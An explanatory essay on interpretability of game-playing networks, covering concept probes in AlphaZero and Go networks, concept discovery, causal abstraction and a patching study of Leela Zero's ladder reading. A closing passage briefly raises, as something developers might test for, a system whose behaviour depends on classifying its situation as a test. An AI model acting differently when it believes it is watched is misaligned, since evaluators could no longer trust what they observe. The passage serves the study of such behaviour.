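| Leela, without search | 109 million | Above 2,600 on Lichess | Some links between present and future moves in selected puzzles |
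| Othello-GPT | 25 million | Predicts legal moves, not good ones | Neurons for 75 to 91% of the legal-move patterns, but with small effects when most are removed |

The smallest network has the fullest explanation, but its size may not be the main reason. AlphaGo's original policy network had only about three times as many weights as the Sokoban network. But Sokoban has no opponent, and the researchers could guess that a plan would give a direction for each square on a route. A plan in Go has to allow for many possible replies, and a single stone may serve several purposes, so researchers wouldn't know in advance which activations to look for.

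Othello-GPT provides little evidence about whether strong game-playing networks plan, because predicting legal moves requires no planning. But it shows that a network can perform a task that has a short exact solution without using that solution in any obvious form. We therefore can't assume that a Go network contains a neat algorithm just because people can think of one.

A convincing "yes" for Go would require a program, written in terms of groups, captures and territory, that could replace a substantial part of a top network. Researchers would swap the program in for that part of KataGo and measure how often the choice of move changed and how much weaker the play became. They would run the test without outside search, which could compensate for the program's mistakes. Someone who hadn't seen the program should choose the test positions and include some very unusual ones. Ladders are an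 obvious place to start, and researchers have already studied how the open-source Go program Leela Zero reads them. But people already know a simple procedure for reading ladders, so the program would also have to replace some of the network's evaluation of which groups are strong and which areas are worth fighting over.

Showing that a network contains no such algorithm is harder, because one could exist that nobody has found. The best approach might be to write programs of increasing length and measure how well each plays without search. If a program of a few thousand lines came within 100 Elo points of the full network, so that the network scored only about 64 per cent against it, most of the network's skill could be described in a form people can read. If each extra thousand rules brought another small improvement and the gap stayed large, the network would be better explained as a collection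 of heuristics.

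## Do human concepts match what the networks represent?

A program written in terms of groups, captures and territory can replace part of a Go network only if those terms fit what the network computes. Chess players talk about king safety (how well protected a king is from attack) and outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't chase a knight away). Go players talk about living groups, which the opponent can no longer capture. If such terms match parts of the network's calculation, researchers already have much of the vocabulary for an intermediate description, but the network may divide up the game differently.

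### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test because it never saw a human game. An image network may represent dogs partly because people chose "dog" as a label, but nobody gave AlphaZero labels for chess ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched its network for human concepts.

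The team defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A concept can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player still has both bishops, or a score, such as mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move. The team took many concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, and repeated this at many points in a training run of a million steps. Each block produces 16,384 activations, and a penalty encouraged the probes to use only a few. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, and the team tested them on others. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured accuracy as:

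r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true score for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average score. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. The team also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that any improvement came from what AlphaZero had learned.

For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. By the tenth block, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also tell whether the player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or faced a threat of mate in one. Detecting the mate threat takes a little look-ahead.

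Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but the choice of moves was less stable. In one standard opening, two of four runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different reply that experts consider equally good. Hobson expected a change of random seed to produce this kind of arbitrary preference, but the concepts seem to be less arbitrary.

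The probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns. This may be because each probe could use only a few activations, which makes it hard to capture information spread over many squares. The probes also sometimes mispredicted Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of the worst cases, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

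### How far the concepts explain the value estimate

McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate, v, from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and each weight w shows how strongly the estimate rises or falls with a concept. When the team used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights ended up close to players' conventional piece values. They then used six broader concepts from Stockfish. Material mattered early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats became important only from about 32,000 steps.

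Kramnik's impressions, which he gave before seeing these results, fit that order. He looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 steps in all 100 games, and he attributed this to a better grasp of material. He thought the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

The weights don't show that the network calculates its estimate by adding up these six concepts, because another calculation could give similar results in most positions. The concepts also seem to describe the earlier blocks better than the later ones. When the team broke the activations down into recurring patterns without human labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later blocks.

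### Go players' words

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) tested whether two networks represent Go terms, using comments that volunteer reviewers had written on 9,524 games. The networks were ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by reinforcement, like AlphaGo Zero, and one trained to imitate human players.

For a few terms, such as the eye, they wrote rules that detect the pattern on the board. An eye is an empty space surrounded by stones of one colour, and a group with two eyes cannot be captured. For the 30 most common terms, they trained probes to predict whether a reviewer would use the word when commenting on a position. They scored each probe by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random position with the feature than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

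Probes for patterns on the board averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, while probes for reviewers' words averaged only 0.68 and 0.70. "Pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks, but "eye" scored 0.67 and 0.73. Much of this gap comes from the comments, because reviewers often don't mention an eye that both players can see.

The patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the reviewers' words were easiest to read in the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues took this as a sign that the later layers contain abstractions similar to those players use. The result could also mean that the later layers contain information about what matters for the next move, which is what reviewers tend to write about.

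A program that uses these words itself may use them incorrectly. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models playing Go can choose a suitable move but explain it inaccurately and misuse terms.

### Later layers and shuffled pieces

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search, and found that human concepts became harder to detect in its later layers. The researchers used a standard set of labelled positions to train three types of probe to detect six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. The best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, not far above guessing.

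Lomasov and colleagues call the later layers "alien", but there are more ordinary explanations. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in AlphaZero for a few concepts, including threats. They suggested that the network either uses the information in an intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. After using control of the centre to choose a move, for example, a network may not need to keep a separate record of it.

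Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are no use. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess lost accuracy on these positions for every concept and every type of probe. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent.

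The paper's summary gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but the 18 drops in its detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average about 7.6. Only four exceed 10 points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. But the drop may instead come from the probes, which could have learned to recognise outposts by clues that are common only in standard chess. Probes trained on Chess960 alone also did poorly, but 40 examples of a concept are very few for a probe that reads at least 1,024 activations.

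Playing strength is a more direct test of whether a network can still play well after the shuffle. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another transformer of the same size on standard chess, though theirs was much weaker. In Chess960 games, 99.4 per cent of its moves were legal. Its Lichess ratings of 1,571 in Chess960 and 1,550 in standard chess were well within the margin of error of each other. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. The network therefore lost some of its skill when the pieces were shuffled,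 but far from all of it.

### Concepts that can be read and concepts that are used

McGrath, Tomlin, Lomasov and their colleagues all relied on probes, so their results don't show whether the networks use these concepts. Suppose a probe can predict from the activations whether White can capture Black's queen. The activations might instead represent something that usually occurs alongside this, such as Black having several undefended pieces, and the choice of move might depend on that.

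Changing the board doesn't always separate two concepts. A longer version of the AlphaZero study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. If researchers move the queen to safety, they also put the king in check. They could edit the activations instead, as the Sokoban and Leela teams did, but a large edit may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

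Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, edited AlphaZero's activations. They grouped puzzles by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each, and found a direction in the activations that represented each theme. Shifting the activations slightly in that direction could make the network's preferred move a correct solution in more of the puzzles. The improvement was largest for directions that had best identified their theme in earlier tests, which suggests that the gain depended on what the directions represent, not just on the disturbance to the activations.

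This is better evidence than a probe provides that human strategic concepts can affect AlphaZero's moves. It doesn't show how much the network relies on them when nobody edits its activations.

### What machines know and people do not

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero projects, thinks human vocabulary can cover only part of what such systems represent. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she pictures two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what machines know. The overlap contains the concepts they share, and the rest of M, written M − H, contains what only machines know.

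She compares the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling between liking and love that grows slowly. A listener would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it properly, and she thinks people will likewise have to learn new concepts to understand machines. She also thinks machines' unexpected behaviour will come from M − H, which makes this region important for safety.

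Kim's main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she hopes for a language in which people could ask a system how it arrived at such a move. She says Go players may be able to explain the move in hindsight, with pages of detail, but don't know how to apply the idea elsewhere.

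AlphaGo's move 37 was a strong move that experts didn't expect, but that doesn't show that it came from a concept they lacked. AlphaGo might have combined familiar considerations in an unusual way, or its search might have followed the consequences further than a person could. We can't tell which without a description of the network at a level between its weights and its goal.

Kim has a stronger argument, based on her own field's record. She says that researchers, including her, tried to force everything a network does into terms people already had. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, she and her colleagues found that the highlighted images looked almost the same after they replaced the network's weights with random ones.

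### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero represents but humans don't have (M − H), and to teach them to people. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because the stronger version might have learned something new there.

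In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to several others. The team assumed that a concept often explains the preference. They looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfies:

v · z⁺<sub>t</sub> ≥ v · z⁻<sub>t</sub> for every step t

Here z⁺<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻<sub>t</sub> is the list for a rejected line. The concept must be at least as strong after each move of the preferred line as at the same point in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists could define a concept that meets this condition, so the method chooses one whose entries are small and mostly zero.

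Most of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, then compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

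The second filter tested for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its list of numbers more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters. But the test only compares positions that occur in games, so it can't rule out that some player already has the idea.

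### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
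|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance could move that average. However, treating each concept as one observation gives a standard error of at least 0.32, based on their published counts. With that larger error, the evidence for a real gain is weaker, though the gain is still unlikely to be pure chance.

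The larger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group. Looking at AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters to expect strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for unusual ideas. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The experiment shows that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's choices after seeing a few examples, but not how many of its concepts people could learn or whether weaker players could learn them.

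One puzzle illustrates a supposedly new concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but AlphaZero seems to combine them in a new way, for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate gain.

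Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people partly in how much weight it gives to familiar concepts. For instance, it gives less weight to material and is quicker to switch play from one side of the board to the other. This suggests that the boundary between the concepts people have (H) and those only the network has (M − H) isn't sharp. If Schut and colleagues are right, we might be able to name many of the concepts the network uses without being able to explain how it combines them.

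### Inventing new words

Some concepts may have no useful description in existing words. Schut and colleagues' best short description of one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would also fit many unrelated plans. They taught with examples instead, but an intermediate description that people can read and check needs names for the concepts.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for describing AI. A good new word would be precise but still useful in many situations. They created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can give people control over a model, but because people already understand length and variety, it doesn't yet show that a word can teach them a concept that only the machine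 had.

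## Can the subproblems a system solves be counted?

If people had words for AlphaGo's concepts, they could start listing the problems it solves to choose a move, but they would still have to decide where one problem ends and the next begins. In the broadest terms, AlphaGo solves a single problem, which is to estimate who would win with perfect play. The rules already determine the answer. Researchers at MIRI study such estimates under the name "logical uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about something that follows from facts you already have.

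A slightly finer description divides the task into two problems, choosing which continuations to examine and judging how good the resulting positions are. That division is easy to see because people designed it. No one designed any divisions inside the networks, and the number of problems they solve depends heavily on how one counts.

### A Go endgame as a sum of games

Counting subproblems works best near the end of a game of Go. By then, stones that neither player can capture often separate the unfinished parts of the board. A move in one region then doesn't change which moves are legal in another or what they are worth. Combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, treats such a board as a sum of separate games. On each turn, a player moves in one of the games, and the final score is the total from all of them.

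Suppose three regions remain, and a move by either player in a region will settle it. The table gives Black's points minus White's in each region.

| Region | If Black moves there | If White moves there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Side | +3 | −1 | 4 |
| Centre | +1 | 0 | 1 |

With regions this simple, the best strategy is to move wherever the difference is largest. If Black starts, Black takes the corner, White takes the side and Black takes the centre, for a total of 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. If Black starts with the side instead, White takes the corner, and the total is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Starting in the centre also gives 0.

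Treating the regions separately saves a lot of work. Players could settle ten regions of this kind in 3,628,800 different orders. But someone who notices that the regions are independent needs only 20 local results, two for each region, and can then sort the regions by size.

The number of regions is a fact about the position, so two people who know the rules should agree on it, but they might disagree about how many of the regions matter. For example, two identical corners might each be worth +4 if Black moves there and −4 if White does. Whenever one player moves in one corner, the opponent can move in the other, and the two results cancel. In combinatorial game theory, the pair is equal to zero, so adding it to any other endgame of this kind adds two regions but never changes the result of best play or gives a player anything more to work out.

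An existing solver can solve endgame puzzles with this structure exactly, so Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, could compare KataGo with perfect play. They built a larger collection of these puzzles, with the exact score and best moves for each. The comparison can reveal KataGo's mistakes but not whether the network treats the regions as separate problems, because a network could find the right move without dividing up the board.

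Researchers could use activation patching to test whether the network handles the regions separately. They could take two boards that differ only in the corner, look for activations that seem to hold the corner's value, and copy them from one run to the other. If the network does handle the regions separately, its choice of move should change exactly as the theory predicts for the new corner, and its estimates for the side and the centre should stay the same. The experiment would also provide evidence on Filan's question of whether Go networks have discovered the mathematics of the late endgame.

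### How a ko joins two regions

The sum can fail even when no stone in one region touches the other. The cause is usually a ko, a shape in which one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately capture back, restoring the earlier position. The rules forbid recreating an earlier position, so the second player has to move somewhere else first and will look for a ko threat, a move so damaging that the opponent has to answer it.

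Suppose Black has just captured in a ko, and it is White's turn. If Black connects the stones, Black finishes that region 10 points ahead. If White captures back and connects, the region is even. In another region, White can threaten to gain 12 points, but Black can answer with one move and lose nothing.

The region with the threat is worth 0 on its own, because Black will answer. The ko region on its own is worth 10 to Black, because White can't recapture immediately and has no other useful move. The two values add up to 10.

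The real board is worth 0, not that total, because Black should answer White's threat. If Black answers, White captures back in the ko, Black has no threat to make in return, and White connects, so the total is 0. If Black ignores the threat and connects in the ko, White takes the 12 points, and the total is 10 − 12 = −2.

Someone could reasonably count one problem on this board, because a player can't solve either region alone, or two, one per region. Go players often count the ko threats on each side as a separate step, which would make three. The rules determine the value of the position but not which count is right.

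Distant stones can also affect each other in ways other than ko. Earlier in the game, few stones are certain to survive, so the board rarely has any fully independent regions. The method that gives the clearest count therefore applies mainly late in the game, when a strong program needs the least judgement.

### Counting lines, simulations and features

Even without a ko, counting complete lines of play gives a different number from counting regions. Take two independent regions, each a local problem with a fixed sequence of four moves. Ignoring whose turn it is, we can choose any four of the eight turns for the moves in one region, which gives C(8,4) = 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 orders. If the players alternate and Black starts both sequences, White must answer each Black move in the same region, because Black is due to move next in the other one. That leaves C(4,2) = 6 orders for the same two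 local problems.

Counting simulations is easier, since the search code keeps a tally, but the tally mostly measures computing time. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero's design, used up to 1,600 search steps per move in training, while people often give it millions in a real game, according to Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). The position doesn't contain a thousand times as many problems just because the program runs longer. The network can also choose a good move with no outside search, so a count of simulations would miss everything it does alone.

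The search and the network may sometimes answer the same question, such as whether a ladder captures its target. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Go player xela pointed out that Leela Zero's policy network might recognise immediately whether the capture works, or the search might find out by following the chase, which can take about 60 moves. If both happen, we could count one subproblem, because there is only one question, or two, because the program answers it in two ways.

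Researchers who want to count what is inside a network often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a combination of entries from a dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each entry d is a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learns in training, and b is a constant. Each f measures how strongly its entry is present for the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few entries describe any one input. Researchers hope each entry, or feature, will stand for one concept, even when single neurons respond to a mixture of concepts.

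The researcher chooses n, the size of the dictionary, before training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives the right set of features. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the same language model, then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and others were more specialised versions of entries it already had.

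A large dictionary therefore finds more than a small one, but its entries aren't basic units either. When Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the dictionary entries, an entry for Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. Similarly, a small dictionary for a Go network might have one entry for groups with two eyes, while a larger one might have separate entries for such groups in the corner, on the side and in the centre. Both could be accurate, but neither would give the true number of subproblems.

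Counting the network's own units doesn't avoid this difficulty. In Leela Zero, the last step of the value estimate is a weighted sum of 256 numbers. Du found that 201 of the weights are practically zero, six raise the estimate and 49 lower it. The 55 numbers that affect the estimate all come from a single 19 by 19 grid, and each depends on a checkerboard pattern of points in it. The numbers that raise the estimate use one set of points, and those that lower it use a similar set shifted by one column. It might make more sense to count two quantities instead of 55, the evidence that the player to move will win and the evidence that the player will lose.

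### A subproblem as a value that researchers can swap

Causal abstraction gives a more exact definition of a subproblem. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to test whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm that people have written down. A subproblem is a variable in that algorithm, and researchers have to find the part of the network's activations that holds its value.

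To test whether part of a network's activations matches a variable in a simpler algorithm, researchers patch that part from one input into another and make the same swap with the variable. If the network's output then agrees with the algorithm's, and keeps agreeing for other pairs of inputs, they have evidence that the network uses that variable. Unlike ordinary activation patching, this test requires the output to change in the way the algorithm predicts.

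Consider a tiny network that decides whether to start a ladder. It has three inputs, each either 0 or 1. The input p is 1 if the near half of the ladder's path is clear, q is 1 if the far half is clear, and v is 1 if the stones are worth capturing. Someone proposes this algorithm:

1. Set L to 1 if p and q are both 1, and otherwise to 0.
2. Start the ladder if L and v are both 1.

Here L is the answer to a subproblem, whether the ladder works. The network itself computes:

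h₁ = max(0, p + q − 1)

h₂ = v

output = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

An output of 1 means "start the ladder". We suspect that h₁ holds L, so we run the network on two boards and swap only the value of h₁.

| Run | p | q | v | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Board 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Board 1 with h₁ from Board 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Board 1, the stones are worth capturing but the ladder fails. On Board 2, the ladder works but the stones aren't worth capturing. The network doesn't start a ladder on either board, but it starts one after the swap. The algorithm predicts the same result, because it now has L = 1 from Board 2 and v = 1 from Board 1. The eight possible boards form 64 ordered pairs, and the network's move matches the algorithm's prediction on all of them.

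The test can also reject a plausible account. Another algorithm first checks whether q and v are both 1, calls the result M, and starts the ladder if p and M are both 1. It gives the same answer as the original algorithm on all eight boards, so watching the network play can't distinguish them. But if h₁ held M, the swap in the table should have left the output at 0, because M is 0 on Board 2. Matching M to h₂, or to both units together, fails for other pairs of boards. So "does the ladder work?" is a subproblem in this network, but "is the far half clear and the capture worthwhile?" isn't.

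Even here, the definition doesn't give a single number. A cruder algorithm, "start the ladder if all three inputs are 1", also matches the network, but has no variable between the inputs and the output. The number of subproblems is therefore zero or one, depending on which correct account is used. The more detailed account is more informative, but someone still has to decide how much detail to include before counting.

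### Several algorithms can pass the same test

Choosing a level of detail would be a minor problem if only one algorithm passed the test at each level. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was the case in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

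They followed researchers' two usual strategies. One is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own and then work out what it does. Many parts could reproduce the behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its variables, as in the ladder example. Several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

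Finding the same variable in several places is often harmless. If the toy network had another layer that passed h₁ along unchanged, L would match a unit in both layers, but nobody would say that the network solves the problem twice. Finding several different algorithms is more serious, because they can have different variables and so give different lists of subproblems. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That standard is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't determine how many subproblems the network solves, because two equally useful explanations may contain different numbers of steps.

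There is also a deeper problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on the map, the mathematical function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers need a map because a variable's value may be spread over thousands of activations in a large network, while in the toy network one unit held the whole answer. Most studies allow only linear maps, which do little more than take weighted sums, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

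The map can do the computation itself. If every input produces different activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input from them, compute whatever variable the researcher asked for, and produce new activations that lead to the desired output. This would fail at the toy network's middle layer, because h₁ is 0 for three of the four combinations of p and q, and no map can recover which of the three produced it. Large networks have far more activations and are much less likely to completely lose the distinction between two inputs.

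Sutter and colleagues experimented with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The models couldn't complete sentences such as "Yesterday, John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" with the right name. But with a sufficiently flexible map, they passed the swap test with 100 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that can.

Allowing only linear maps blocks this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against the quality of the match. Still, a match is more convincing when the swap copies a few activations without any trained map, because the researcher's tools can then do little of the computation themselves. The best evidence for a subproblem in a Go network comes from a swap of this kind.

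### Looking for one subproblem in Leela Zero

Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to know how Leela Zero's network judges ladders. In a ladder, each move by the attacker threatens to capture the defender's stones, and each reply extends them one step along a staircase. When the staircase reaches the edge of the board, the defender runs out of room and loses the stones. But if the defender already has a stone on the route, called a ladder breaker, the threatened stones can connect to it and escape.

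Ladders suit this kind of study because the right answer is usually clear and may depend on a stone far away. KataGo would have been a poor choice because ordinary code checks for ladders and gives its network the results as input. Leela Zero's network receives only the recent board positions and whose turn it is. Its largest version has 47 million weights in 40 blocks, each with two convolutions of 256 channels.

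Du created 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a distant stone, the breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it. The network clearly uses the distant stone, and does so without any outside search.

The next experiment copied activations from the board with a breaker into the run without one, and measured how far the probability moved towards its value on the board with a breaker:

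effect = (patched − clear) / (blocked − clear)

All three quantities are log probabilities of the ladder move. "Clear" is the value without a breaker, −0.925 on average, and "blocked" is the value with one, −3.375. A patch that does nothing scores 0 per cent, and one that fully reproduces the breaker's effect scores 100 per cent.

Copying channel 118 in the first five layers had the largest effect, 79.9 per cent, which is enough to reduce a probability of 39.7 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. Channel 244 had the next largest, 15.7 per cent. The patch to channel 118 changed only 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 layers output. The objection from Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply to this result, because Du copied an existing channel without training a map to find it.

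These percentages are not shares of a whole, because some of the network's late layers make it less confident in the ladder move when the path is clear. As a reader of the study pointed out, the effects of separate patches could therefore include negative numbers, and the positive ones could add up to more than 100 per cent. So we can't conclude that channel 118 is four fifths of the ladder subproblem and that another fifth is still missing.

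The network doesn't have enough layers to read a ladder by working through the chase move by move. Information in it can move at most two points per layer in each direction. On Du's example board, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the square where the attacker would play, and by then the network has computed its answer. When Du drew the activations on the board, some channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but patching showed that they didn't affect the result. Counting subproblems from these pictures would include one that the network doesn't use for this decision. Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics, unlike the Sokoban networks, which build up a plan over repeated passes.

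### What channel 118 represents

Channel 118 seems to indicate whether there is a suitable stone in a certain direction, even when nothing is being chased there. Du found that moving one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder completely changed the network's choice of move, but the channel's activations stayed almost the same. It would therefore be wrong to label the channel "this ladder works" or "this ladder fails". Some other part of the network must detect that a ladder has started and combine that with the information from channel 118, but Du didn't identify that part.

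The choice of test positions can affect which subproblem we find. On boards that all contain a ladder, "is there a breaker?" and "does the ladder fail?" have the same answer, so we can't separate the two questions by swapping between those boards and need to include boards without a ladder.

The network has to learn ladders separately for each of the four diagonal directions, though people also think of a ladder as one technique. Channel 118 serves ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du, found signs of a similar early channel for each of the other directions. So we could count one ladder problem or four. The network doesn't solve any of them for every length, since its judgement was much worse for ladders shorter or longer than the two starting lengths in the experiment. Long ladders are rare in its training games because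 strong players usually see the outcome and stop.

The answer is concentrated in channel 118, but the calculation that produces it is spread across many channels. Du traced the inputs to channel 118 and found 154 important combinations of layer and channel, involving 89 different channels in the first four layers. Together they reproduced only 31.5 per cent of the effect of the breaker, about two fifths of what channel 118 achieves. After the fifth layer, the information spreads out again. Du considered mapping the whole route from input to output, but such a map would cover 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. The largest comparable map at the time, for a small language model, covered 156 components. Du decided that the calculation was impractical and that the result would be too large to be meaningful.

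A count that assigned one subproblem to each point of the board would miss the network's judgement of whether to pass, which depends on the whole board. By examining the weights, Du found that the network mainly stores this judgement along the top edge, in rows of activations that would otherwise describe the points there. Some channels shift everything else down by one row to make room. Moves near the bottom of the board can also interfere with the calculation. Du therefore predicted that a certain artificial position would make passing more likely than the same position rotated or reflected, even though these positions are equivalent under the rules of Go. The probability of passing was two to three times as high.

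Other subproblems, such as counting a group's liberties (the empty points next to it), may be harder to isolate. A reader of Du's study, an expert Go player who had also trained Go networks, said that strong players care more about how many moves it would really take to capture the group, even though liberties are easy to count and always give a whole number. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the attacker has to make a protective connection first. The number of moves can also depend on which enemy group is in the fight, and a ko can make it something other than a whole number. The reader therefore expected a network to track a fuzzier quantity with several dimensions.

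The same reader thought eyes would be easier to study, since a player hardly ever needs to count past two. If so, some subproblems in Go may have clear boundaries inside a network while others blend into each other, and a single total would not show the difference. The reader had also seen a network develop something very like a map of each side's territory, although it was trained only to predict human moves. This suggests that at least some subproblems come from the game and not from the researcher's choice of labels.

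### Which safety questions need a count

Many safety questions concern one subproblem and have a yes-or-no answer. Developers may want to know whether a system's behaviour depends on it classifying its situation as a test, or whether the learned part of a system does its own planning beyond what people programmed. They can look for the relevant information and change it to see what happens, without dividing up the rest of the network. Du showed that Leela Zero's choice depends on an early signal about ladder breakers without knowing how many other things the network computes.

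A "yes" from this method is much easier to trust than a "no", because patching can miss information that the network also holds elsewhere.

Some arguments seem to depend on a count, such as Dai's concern about the number of ways that parts of a system can interact. But that number depends on the method of counting. The 55 quantities in Leela Zero's value estimate form 1,485 pairs, while the two checkerboards form only one. A large number of pairs is therefore weak evidence that a system is hard to understand, unless someone also shows that many of them affect its output in ways that don't reduce to a simpler pattern.

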